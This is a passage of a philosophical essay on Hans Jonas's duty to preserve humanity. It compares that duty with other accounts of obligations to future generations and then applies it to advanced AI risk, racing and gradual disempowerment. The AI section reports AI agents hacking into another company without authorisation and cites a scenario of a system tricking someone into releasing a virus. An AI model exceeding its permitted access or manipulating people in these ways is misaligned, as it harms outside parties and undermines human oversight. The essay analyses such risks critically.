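Some of Jonas's remarks on politics would have pleased such a ruler. In the later chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he assumed that present trends were leading to a universal catastrophe and asked which kind of government could change course. He wrote that consumption and technical power had to be limited, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". He saw advantages in autocracy, because an autocrat can impose sacrifices without first winning over a majority. He thought Marxist states were better than capitalist ones at teaching frugality, provided they gave up their dreams of abundance. He considered a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and even wondered whether leaders might have to use what Plato called a noble lie, a false story told to citizens for the good of the city.

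Dinneen reviews the critics who read these passages as a programme. Richard Wolin pointed to the benign tyranny and the noble lie. Kerry Whiteside argued that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communist state, and that his reliance on a science few people understand leads to rule by experts. Marianna Gensabella Furnari found the appeal to the noble lie self-contradictory, because it would coerce people into a responsibility they ought to take on freely. Chacón Aguirre sees another danger in the idea that anyone can perceive what human beings truly are, since a ruler might claim to perceive it better than his subjects.

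Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages as part of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas described the tyranny that an ecological collapse would bring so that people would cut their consumption while they still had a choice. The 1979 essay supports Dinneen's reading, since Jonas describes the lifeboat there in order to keep people out of it. Dinneen also notes that Jonas did discuss the failings of actual communist states. After considering the noble lie, Jonas wrote that perhaps "the grim truth can also inspire", and called this the better hope.

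This is a good defence against the charge that Jonas wanted a dictatorship, but it doesn't show that he would have rejected one in an emergency. The warning works only if tyranny might become necessary, and "compelled if necessary" is an instruction for what people should do in that case.

Tiarsmith gives several better reasons to reject the tyranny than Dinneen's reading does. An autocrat also belongs to the present generation and has the same motives to favour it. Even if he cares about the future, his successor may not, and then nobody can stop the successor. He also needs millions of people to cooperate in how they use technology, and they may revolt against sacrifices they don't understand. People outside an elite can take responsibility for a problem even when the science is difficult. They look after their teeth on a dentist's advice without knowing how fluoride works, and voters can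 likewise accept a goal and rely on experts for the means.

Democracies have trouble with long-term duties because future people don't vote, but a democracy can bind itself. Tiarsmith suggests a constitutional provision that judges could enforce against a short-sighted parliament. Germany added a similar provision, on responsibility for future generations, to its constitution in 1994. In 2021, as Chacón Aguirre recounts, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a climate law. To make the government act earlier, the court relied on the freedoms of young people already alive, who would have faced much harsher restrictions after 2030 if the state had delayed.

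Jonas's own imperative also counts against the tyranny he considered. He wanted to preserve people who can take responsibility, and citizens can't take responsibility for a sacrifice if their rulers deceive them about the reasons for it. A short period of emergency rule might leave that capacity intact, but permanent emergency rule would not, and the imperative includes no deadline for a ruler who took power to save humanity to give it back.

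## Other duties toward the future that no future person can claim

Philosophers other than Jonas have also defended duties toward the future that no future person can claim, and governments have put some of them into declarations and constitutions. These duties differ in what they protect, whom they bind, how much choice they leave and whether a breach wrongs anyone. Most of them concern only the conditions in which later people will live. Only a duty that goes further could forbid childlessness, in which everyone freely stops having children and leaves the earth intact, because this would end humanity without spoiling anyone's conditions.

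### Humanity as something worth keeping

The philosopher Johann Frick reaches a conclusion close to Jonas's without any theory of organisms. *On the Survival of Humanity* (Frick 2017) compares two answers to why humanity should survive. The first is that people have a reason to maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. Frick prefers the second, which is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to this value.

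Many people doubt the answer about happy lives because they share what the British philosopher John Broome called the *intuition of neutrality*. On this view, adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, so a couple who decide against a third child haven't made it worse. Anyone who agrees can't object to Childlessness by counting the happy people who will never be born.

Broome himself thought the intuition was "greedy", because something neutral could cancel something bad. Suppose a factory can change Ann's life and also lead to the birth of Bob:

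- A: Ann lives at level 10, and Bob is never born.
- B: Ann lives at level 10, and Bob lives at level 4.
- C: Ann lives at level 9, and Bob lives at level 6.

If adding Bob is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since Bob gains two levels and Ann loses only one. If C were worse than A, B would also be worse than A, which contradicts the intuition. So C is not worse than A. But the only differences between C and A are that Ann is worse off in C, which is bad, and that Bob exists, which is supposed to be neutral. On a larger scale, a government could excuse a policy's harm to living people on the grounds that the policy also led to more births.

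One way out is to ask what people have reason to do instead of ranking the three outcomes. Frick has argued elsewhere, much as Narveson did, that the reason to make people happy applies only if there is a person to make happy. Ann's loss then counts against C, and the chance to create Bob does not count in its favour. But this means that concern for happiness gives nobody a reason to continue humanity, so Frick needs a different reason for continuing it.

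Frick compares humanity with natural wonders and great works of art. Someone who values the tiger wants tigers to survive but needn't want as many of them as possible. Similarly, someone who values humanity for its own sake can be satisfied with a hundred million people. Tiarsmith had trouble explaining why some people are enough if every kept promise is valuable. Frick avoids this problem because he values humanity as a whole rather than adding up the value of its members.

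Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, counts Frick among those who stress the conservation of valuable things that already exist. Conserving a thing is different from producing as much value as possible. For example, the owner of a fine old bridge may have a reason to keep it even if a slightly better one could replace it. The idea of conservation fits Childlessness well, because the last generation would be ending something that exists. Jonas could not make full use of this idea, since he valued organisms for their striving and humanity as a whole does not strive. Frick can apply it to humanity because his view also covers other things that don't strive, such as paintings and languages.

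It is less clear what has to survive. Frick imagines a series of separate human generations, each starting from scratch and never learning that any came before it. *'Humanity'* quotes him as saying that the species survives in this case, "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". The article objects that he makes humanity sound like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. That seems too harsh, since a choir can outlast all its original singers and still need singers to exist. If the value of humanity lies partly in what people hand on, it comes in degrees, and people could lose much of it without dying out. Jonas set a simpler standard, since each of the separate generations would satisfy his imperative if its members were free and responsible.

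Frick writes of moral reasons rather than duties. He could derive a duty from these reasons by adapting Raz's argument that respect for art binds the owner of the Van Gogh. The resulting duty would bind anyone able to affect humanity's survival, and nobody could claim its performance.

### Whether Jonas improves on Frick

*The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, rereads Jonas in light of recent warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and argues that he has the better account. His view starts from an "iterative" responsibility, in which being responsible includes making sure that there will still be responsible beings. The paper claims that this view has several advantages because it rests neither on a need to create happy people nor on humanity's final value. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler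 argued that much of what people value depends on their expecting others to live after them. The paper objects that he and Frick offer only weak reasons to prevent extinction, which other concerns can defeat.

A reason can be strong even if other concerns can defeat it. The reason not to break a surgeon's arm is very strong, though other concerns defeat it if she is about to shoot someone. Frick's view may even have an advantage in allowing that something can outweigh humanity's survival. If the only way to continue humanity were to force women to bear children, Frick could say that the value of humanity doesn't justify this. A follower of Jonas who wants to say the same must also admit that the duty has limits, or at least that some means of enforcing it are impermissible.

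Jonas, like Frick, probably needs final value, because his late argument fails the promising test unless the capacity for responsibility is itself a value of the highest kind. So the two disagree mainly about what has final value.

Jonas's late argument assumes that responsibility would end with humanity. If astronomers discovered a planet of beings who kept promises, cared for their sick and argued about justice, that assumption would be false, and the argument would lose much of its force. Frick's argument would be unaffected, just as the existence of other languages doesn't give Welsh speakers less reason to keep their own going. Jonas could reply that the idea of Man requires human beings in particular, but then he would be valuing humanity for its own sake, as Frick does.

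The two views differ more clearly if later people will be miserable. For Jonas, even a forecast of misery doesn't release people from the duty. Frick can count the suffering as a reason against humanity continuing. The conference paper raises a doubt about Jonas's position here, since a pessimist may think that enough suffering is worse than nonexistence.

The paper is more convincing on what moves people to act. It criticizes much of the recent philosophy of future generations as oddly impersonal and favors Jonas's starting point, the bond between parent and child. Parents bring a particular person into the world without asking them, and Jonas saw an "element of impersonal guilt" in this. The paper suggests that the responsibility parents feel can widen into a concern for human beings in general. This seems truer to experience than the idea that people feel about humanity as they feel about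 a painting. It also helps explain why most people would find Childlessness sad. But people can be sad about things that nobody has a duty to prevent, and a person who has no children and feels no such bond would still need a reason to act.

### Duties to help

Kant's duty of *beneficence*, the duty to help others, leaves even more choice than Jonas's. Kant imagined a man whose life is going well and who sees others struggling, but who wants neither to harm nor to help them. A world in which everybody lived by this rule could exist, unlike one in which everybody made false promises. But Kant thought the man could not *want* such a world, because he may need help himself one day. So he must make other people's happiness one of his own aims. Kant added that morality can require this aim without fixing how far people must go to pursue it. The man can therefore choose whom to help and how, but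 he can't decide to help no one.

The duty of beneficence extends to later people in so far as they will have needs. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant wrote that each generation has a duty to influence posterity so that it keeps improving, and that each passes this duty on to the next. But he assumed that there would be a next generation. A couple who have no children have not refused help to anybody, so childlessness does not breach the duty of beneficence.

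A Kantian might try the same test on the rule of having no children. Someone who lives by this rule will grow old, and he can hardly want a world with no young people to look after him. This would be a serious objection in any real society. In Childlessness, though, people have stored food and built machines to look after the old, so the last of them can want that world without expecting to go hungry. A duty based on people's need for help can't explain why humanity should continue when nobody needs it to.

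Onora O'Neill applied Kant's idea to people who are in no position to insist on their rights. In her 1988 essay "Children's Rights and Children's Lives", she argued that philosophers who start from rights overlook some of what adults owe children. Every child has a right not to be beaten, because everyone can refrain from beating every child. Children also need kindness and attention to develop, but no adult can give these to every child, and nothing yet settles which adult must give them to which child. O'Neill concluded that adults have an imperfect obligation to provide this care, but that no right corresponds to it.

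This supports Jonas's general view that some duties have no matching rights. But claims can be missing for different reasons. A child in O'Neill's example has no one to make a claim on because no one has assigned the work to anyone in particular. If a city opens a school and appoints a teacher, each pupil can then demand the teacher's attention. No institution could give such a claim to people who will never exist. The duty of existence can gain a claimant only when a new person comes into the world, and by then people have already done part of what the duty requires.

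O'Neill's point about institutions still applies to the people who must carry out the duty. Without an agreement on which state limits which danger, each state can leave the work to the others. A treaty could assign the tasks, and states could then hold one another to them, but the underlying duty would still be owed to no one.

### A debt to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that a unanimous decision to bring about human extinction would wrong our forebears who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. It would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

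The argument depends on an idea of trust. Suppose a woman sells her house to send her niece to medical school. Kaczmarek and Beard would say that she has entrusted her niece with a duty to get as much good as possible out of the sacrifice. If the niece drops out on a whim, she wrongs her aunt, even if the aunt has died. In their view, people now alive have likewise benefited from great sacrifices that soldiers, reformers and parents made for later generations, and ending humanity would waste those sacrifices.

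If this is right, Childlessness has victims. Narveson, who wanted every moral reason to concern somebody, might then have to accept a duty to continue humanity. The duty would be directed, though the people it is owed to can't demand anything or release anyone from it.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replied that realising the benefits of a sacrifice can mean different things. A soldier dies in 1944 so that the children of his town can grow up free. They grow up free and die in old age in the 2020s. In one sense, his sacrifice has achieved everything he died for, and nothing that happens in 2200 can change that. In another sense, it keeps producing benefits as long as the town has free inhabitants, so the end of humanity would end those benefits. The argument depends on the second sense, but many people who made sacrifices had only the first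 in mind.

She also doubts that we have a duty to do something just because it would make someone's sacrifice more worthwhile. The niece's case seems to support her. If the niece finishes her training, works as a doctor for twenty years and then wants to become a gardener, she could make her aunt's sacrifice still more worthwhile by remaining a doctor, but few people would say that she must. And some of our ancestors died for causes that nobody should continue, such as spreading their religion by force.

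Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. If they do not, it is hard to see what further good the soldier's sacrifice would lose if nobody were born after 2100. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a related assumption in another article, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019). Frick and Finneron-Burns had both argued that the fact that happy people would never be born does not make extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek object to the premise that merely possible people have no claim on us, drawing on a late suggestion by Parfit that existing can be good *for* a person without being *better* for her than never existing.

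Parfit's suggestion explains the feeling that a happy woman is lucky to have been born. But she receives this benefit only if she is born, so Jonas's argument from the missing claimant still holds. The suggestion also raises a problem for a duty owed to the dead. If each new happy life is a benefit that makes past sacrifices more worthwhile, and we must get as much good from those sacrifices as possible, we seem to owe our ancestors the largest happy population we can manage, which is much more than Jonas asked for.

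### UNESCO's declaration on humankind

Few official documents treat humanity's existence as something people must secure. The clearest exception is the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 1997. Under its third article, present generations should strive to maintain and perpetuate humankind, with due respect for human dignity, and nobody may undermine the nature and form of human life.

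Jonas had paired the existence of humanity with its essence in much the same way. This similarity doesn't show that one text influenced the other, but it makes the declaration useful for comparison. A generation that had no children would go against the article, since it would not be striving to perpetuate humanity. Breeding a population unable to question an order would also go against it, if "the nature and form of human life" includes the capacity for responsibility.

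The third article applies to present generations as a whole, and the word "strive" gives them wide latitude, since a generation that tried and failed would have complied. The declaration is not a treaty, so no court can punish a state for ignoring it. Its title refers to responsibilities, although experts meeting in Tenerife in 1994 had proposed a declaration of the human *rights* of future generations. The change improves the third article, because a right to the perpetuation of humankind would lose its holders as soon as anyone violated it.

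Later UN texts still mention the declaration. UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in Relation to Climate Change* (2017) refers to it in its opening lines, and the United Nations cited it in eight common principles on future generations for use across its agencies. But the emphasis has moved towards people's needs and rights. The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024) explains that people's concern tends to weaken the further they look ahead, so duties to the future are commonly expressed as what present generations owe their children and grandchildren. That may be the best way to win support, but many of those children are already alive, and a duty to leave one's grandchildren a decent world does not settle whether to have any.

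### Germany's constitution and the unborn

Article 20a of the German constitution, the Basic Law, is narrower than UNESCO's article but has the force of law. In the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' English text, *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the state must protect "the natural foundations of life and animals", mindful of its responsibility toward future generations. The article binds the legislature, the government and the courts. It protects conditions such as a stable climate, so the last generation of humans would not violate it if they left those conditions intact.

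Four complaints against Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 raised the question of whether people not yet born have rights under the German constitution. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, but left most of what would happen after that undecided. The complainants included children, people living on German islands, residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations.

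The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* held that unborn people and future generations have no fundamental rights at present. The judges found that the state has a duty to protect future generations, which follows from the constitutional protection of life and health, but they called this duty "solely objective". German lawyers call a duty purely *objective* if it binds the state without giving anyone a *subjective* right, meaning a right its holder can go to court over. An objective duty is close to what philosophers call a non-directed duty.

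The judges treated Article 20a in the same way. They noted that the legislature had considered and rejected an individual right to environmental protection in 1994, which is why the article is not in the constitution's list of fundamental rights. The court dismissed the complaint that the two environmental associations had brought as "advocates of nature", because German law does not let them sue on nature's behalf.

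The living complainants in Germany partly won, with an argument about their own future freedom. Nearly everything people do causes some emissions, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so a country that wants to stop warming at a given level has a limited amount left to emit. Suppose it has 100 units left and its laws let people emit 90 of them by 2030. Only 10 remain for everyone living there afterwards, and the state will have to ban within a few years activities it could have phased out over decades. The court held that the Act had already built in these later restrictions. Since nobody could undo the emissions, a fifteen-year-old did not have to wait until 2031 to complain. Residents of Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument because German restrictions would never apply to them. The judges gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out what would happen after 2030.

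*Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* calls this the invention of a duty to respect the fundamental rights of living generations in the future. People not yet born will benefit from the ruling, but that is because their lives will overlap with those of complainants who are already alive. In Childlessness, there would be no such overlap after a certain date, and no one would have any restriction to fear.

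The ruling also shows how a court can test a duty that is owed to no one. Any law that restricts a fundamental right must be compatible with the rest of the constitution, including Article 20a. So when a living person complains about the restriction, the judges also examine whether the state has done its duty toward the future. They found no breach of Article 20a, but they could consider the question this way only because living people had complained about the Act.

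The state has considerable latitude because, as the court explained, a duty to protect leaves open how to carry it out, whereas a right against interference forbids particular conduct. Judges will find a breach only if the state does nothing, takes plainly unsuitable or inadequate measures, or falls far short of the goal. The state may also weigh climate protection against other constitutional interests, whereas under Jonas's wager rule no gain can justify gambling with humanity's existence. But the court added that climate protection gains weight as warming gets worse. The state's latitude therefore shrinks over time, as it does for a population that keeps putting off having children.

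The judges came close to Jonas's distinction between survival and genuine human life. They considered a climate so altered that people could stay alive only through extreme protective measures that left no room for meaningful social, cultural and political life. In that case, they thought, a guarantee of minimum ecological standards might matter in its own right, beyond the protection of life, health and property. They did not have to decide this, because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and set climate targets, so the state had not ignored the danger.

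In March 2025 Germany amended the Basic Law to permit a large special fund financed by borrowing. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, 100 billion euros of it must go to climate projects that help reach net-zero emissions. The amendment provides money for the state to carry out its duty but gives future people no new right, and they will have to repay some of the loans.

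### Rights for the generations that will exist

Human rights experts took the opposite view from the German court in the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023). They assert that future generations are already entitled to human rights, because none of the main human rights treaties limits rights to people now alive. They meant both to clarify existing international law and to develop it. Fifty-eight people, many of them current or former UN experts, endorsed the text in a personal capacity, but it does not bind any state.

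Under these principles, a state violates the rights of future generations as soon as it fails to meet its obligations, even if the people affected will not be born for a century. Their representatives could go to court for them, and the drafters suggest guardians, ombudspersons and reserved seats in parliament. The environmental associations that failed in Germany would have had a much better chance. If a project may harm future people, its proponents must show that it is safe, and the burden of proof grows with the size and irreversibility of the danger. The drafters also list remedies, including restored ecosystems, compensation and public apologies.

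These proposals suit the people of the ruined world, who will exist and will lack clean water. In their case, the drafters and the German judges disagree mainly about timing (whether these people have rights now) and procedure (whether someone can sue on their behalf). The judges wrote only that future generations do not *yet* have fundamental rights, and still required the state to protect those generations.

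But the drafters define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". If nobody is born after 2100, no one later fits the definition, and Childlessness violates no right in the text. The drafters do list developing and using weapons of mass destruction as violations. A state that builds such weapons endangers people who will live if the weapons are never used. Yet if a war killed everyone, there would be no later generations whose rights it had violated, and the crime would consist entirely of what it did to the living. The preamble calls human generations "an unbroken continuum" that new members continually renew. Jonas wanted to protect this continuity, whereas the drafters assumed it and based the rights on it.

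The International Court of Justice was more cautious in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, where it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting the rules that already bind states. This reading can make a state's existing duties stricter, but it leaves open whether a state must ensure that there are later generations.

| Duty | What it protects | To whom it is owed | Who is bound | Latitude | Existence or conditions |
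|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's duty of existence | Genuine human life | No one | Humanity together, especially states | How, by whom and with how many people | Existence first, then conditions |
| Sustaining humanity for its own sake | Humanity, including what people hand on | No one | Anyone who can affect its survival | Means and numbers | Existence |
| Beneficence and O'Neill's imperfect obligations | Other people's aims and development | People in need, none of whom can claim it until someone assigns the task | Every person | Whom to help, when and how much | Conditions |
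| Honouring past sacrifices | The good those sacrifices made possible | The dead | Those who benefited | Little, if people must get as much good from them as possible | Existence, if being born is a benefit |
| UNESCO's 1997 declaration, article 3 | Humankind and the nature and form of human life | No one | Present generations | Wide, since they need only strive | Existence and essence |
| Article 20a of the Basic Law | The natural foundations of life, and animals | No one who can sue over it | The German state | Wide, but shrinking as the danger grows | Conditions |
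| Human rights of future generations | The rights of later people | The generations that will exist | States, businesses and individuals | Some choice of measures | Conditions |

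## What the imperative implies for building advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI hope it will cure diseases and make people richer, and some also think it could kill everyone. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Jonas's wager rule forbids staking humanity's existence or essence to make life better. Whether it forbids advanced AI depends on how likely the disaster is and on what would happen if nobody built the technology.

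### What experts estimate

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. This was his personal view about future systems, and he thought current models posed little risk. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton calls 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

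In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people given this wording answered with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so some of them must have given much higher figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group worded the question in four ways, and the median was 10 per cent for one wording and 5 per cent for the other three. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites about 10 per cent as the median view in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), but only one of the four wordings produced that figure.

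The latest surveys don't cover extinction alone either. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 2 per cent if AI advances slowly and 10 per cent if it advances rapidly. Such a catastrophe could kill more than 800 million people and still leave over seven billion. In October the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, though nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity on the whole.

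Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a figure.

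Many researchers worry more about other dangers than about human extinction. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI and found "a very different story" from a fixation on extinction, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose three main concerns for the years up to 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent. But researchers who worry more about other dangers may still think that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction is far too high.

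### AI built to make life better

Suppose a company wants to build a system more capable than any human being, solely to improve people's lives. A 5 per cent risk of extinction is more than 16,000 times Arthur Compton's limit of about three in a million for the atomic bomb. Even a risk of 0.05 per cent, one of the lowest estimates in the academic literature, is over 160 times that limit. The wager rule forbids the project on either estimate, whereas someone who calculates expected value would need to know which was right, because a large enough benefit could outweigh the smaller risk.

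Jonas's imperative doesn't forbid most AI. A program that reads X-rays or translates letters gives nobody a credible way to end humanity, and the alarming risk estimates concern future systems that people might be unable to control. The imperative also allows people to build such systems later, if they can first make the risk small enough.

The verdict still depends on whether the warnings should be taken seriously. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt that they should. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many papers inferred general intelligence from performance in games and tests, or assumed that machines would become conscious. Many also put probabilities on events that nobody can model reliably. Almost none considered the chips, data centres, investment and political conditions that such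 an AI would depend on. They conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" and that policymakers should not prioritise them.

This criticism makes it hard to treat 5 or 10 per cent as a measurement. Such figures summarise what people believe, and companies that sell AI may gain from the belief that it is immensely powerful. But the conclusion could still be true even if the argument for it is weak. Bareis and his colleagues also acknowledge that their two databases don't cover every scientific view in the field.

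L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. So AI systems have already done serious things that nobody authorised, though nothing close to causing extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that one wrong step in making a virus can ruin the whole process.

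Xing's reply is a good reason to think such a plan would probably fail, but not that its chance of success is below a few in a million. Cosmic rays provided reassuring evidence about the Brookhaven collider, but nobody has equally reassuring evidence about machines more intelligent than people. Since competent forecasters disagree, Jonas would have governments act on the worse forecast, and the wager rule would then forbid building such machines merely to improve life.

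Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, reaches a similar conclusion with less evidence. He uses Jonas to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems. Henriques says he lacks the technical competence to judge Yudkowsky's forecast, but thinks the mere possibility of destruction justifies a pause. He repeats Jonas's words about treating the possible as certain, but doesn't address the problem that the same reasoning would have stopped the collider.

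Henriques also compares the consequences of being wrong. If the critics of AI are right and nobody pauses, everyone dies, but if they are wrong and people do pause, he thinks the world loses only some technical progress and some competition between companies. Patients whom AI could have saved might also die. The wager rule doesn't let that loss justify a risk of extinction, so his comparison is still an argument against building AI to improve life. But it leaves out the possibility that AI would help humanity survive.

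### AI built as protection

The wager rule allows people to risk humanity's existence if doing so lowers the total chance of extinction and there is no safer way to lower it. Someone could defend advanced AI on this ground, since it might help stop a pandemic or divert a comet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures allow a rough test of this defence. In the slow case, the median expert attributes about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2 per cent, and that is 30 per cent of the total, the total risk is about 7 per cent.

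| Chance by 2100 of a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity | Caused by AI | From any cause | From other causes, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances slowly | 2% | about 7% | about 5% |
| AI advances rapidly | 10% | 15% | about 5% |

On these figures, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the risk from AI and does not reduce the risk from anything else. Even if it eliminated all the other risk, the total would still rise from 7 to 10 per cent. These totals are approximate because they combine medians from different questions. The figures also concern the loss of a tenth of humanity, and the same may not hold for the loss of everyone.

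A lower estimate of the danger reverses the result. Bareis and colleagues cite a paper by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who think that one way of designing AI systems could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. If advanced AI added only that much risk and lowered the risk from pandemics by one percentage point, it would make humanity safer. The verdict on protective AI therefore depends on the disputed forecasts, while the verdict on AI for improvement does not.

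Those who defend building advanced AI as protection against other dangers also have to show that nothing safer would work. Governments can store vaccines, watch for new diseases and regulate the laboratories that make viruses. A program that only designs vaccines may help as much as a general system would, with much less danger of people losing control of it. Because dangers such as comets are rare, people could also wait several decades while they learn to build AI more safely.

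Companies more often say they must build advanced AI because a less careful rival will otherwise build it first. Suppose the rival's system would carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and a careful company could build one with a 6 per cent chance. If the careful company were certain to finish first, and this made the rival give up, joining the race would lower the risk. But joining may also make the rival hurry. If that raises the rival's risk to 14 per cent, and *p* is the careful company's chance of winning, the total risk is

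0.06*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*) = 0.14 − 0.08*p*.

This is below 10 per cent only if *p* is more than one half. A company that joins is therefore relying on guesses about its own care, its lead and its rival's reaction, and it has a financial interest in all of them. The rival can make the same calculation and also conclude that it is the careful one. Both then take a risk they could avoid if they could agree to stop. If an agreement is possible, the exception requires them to choose it because it is safer.

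A government may fear something worse than a careless company, such as a hostile state that uses AI to impose a permanent tyranny. Such a tyranny would threaten humanity's essence, while a race to prevent it could threaten humanity's existence, and Jonas did not say which comes first. A race could also damage freedom in the countries that hope to protect it. If AI advances rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040.

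Yudkowsky proposed tracking the sale of the chips used to train AI and, as a last resort, bombing data centres that break the rules. But an air strike on a nuclear power could start a war that also threatens humanity, so the strike would have to pass the same test as the AI it was meant to stop, including the condition that no safer option was available.

### Who has to stop

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, but his reason for exempting private conduct doesn't cover an AI company if Hubinger is right about what its work could do. The imperative would then bind the company directly, as it would a scientist who could release a lethal virus, and the lack of a law would not excuse it.

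No company or state can end the danger alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require every relevant company and government to take part. Henriques quotes the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that people treat the race as inevitable and then use that to justify going faster. Each developer may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but it can still offer to stop if the others do, accept inspections that would make the offer credible, and support a law that binds them all. The United States and China can do the most because their companies lead the field.

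During 2026 many people in the industry asked for a way to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026). By September industry leaders were making similar calls, though one expert thought a slowdown might be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War (CNA, *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Coxon raised the possibility of temporary limits on making AI more capable if safety measures could not keep pace, according to Financial Express. In October nearly 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey favoured slower development, and 15.7 per cent favoured a temporary halt. In November the US government was still relying on a voluntary arrangement in which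 intelligence agencies examine new models before release, according to TVW. A pause keeps the choice open, as Jonas wanted, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it likes. The wager rule would require it to wait until the risk was acceptably small.

### Handing over decisions

People could also survive but give up the decisions they used to be responsible for. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) calls this *gradual disempowerment* and treats it as one route to extinction. For Jonas it would matter even if everyone lived, because it threatens humanity's essence. For the same reason, AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment suits his imperative better than a question about extinction alone.

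A town council might ask an AI system to draft its budget. If the drafts are good, the councillors might change less each year, until after twenty years none of them could write a budget or spot a mistake in one. The same could happen in courts, hospitals and ministries. In the L.A. Times article, David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, points out that people already delegate to AI decisions about whom to kill in war.

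Delegation by itself is harmless. People who follow a dentist's advice remain responsible for their teeth, because they can question it or refuse treatment. The councillors likewise remain responsible as long as they can understand the reasons for the budget and reject it, but they lose that responsibility when they can no longer do either.

*The Ethics of Responsibility* (2025) applies Jonas to a related problem, the disappearance of responsibility among the people who create, train, own and use intelligent machines. If a machine recommends the wrong target, for example, the officer and the programmer can blame each other. A law can correct this by settling in advance who must answer for the machine. But it can't help if nobody can still judge the machine's recommendations, which is closer to what Jonas feared.

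Giving machines permanent control of energy, weapons, medicine and food, with nobody able to overrule them, would damage humanity's essence even if the machines governed well. Jonas thought that people are responsible only for what is in their power, and people governed this way would have no say in whether humanity continued. They would still look after their children, keep promises and quarrel about what is fair, so they would have the capacity for responsibility and the imperative might seem satisfied. But their responsibility would no longer extend to the duty of existence. The wager rule forbids staking humanity's essence for the sake of better government.

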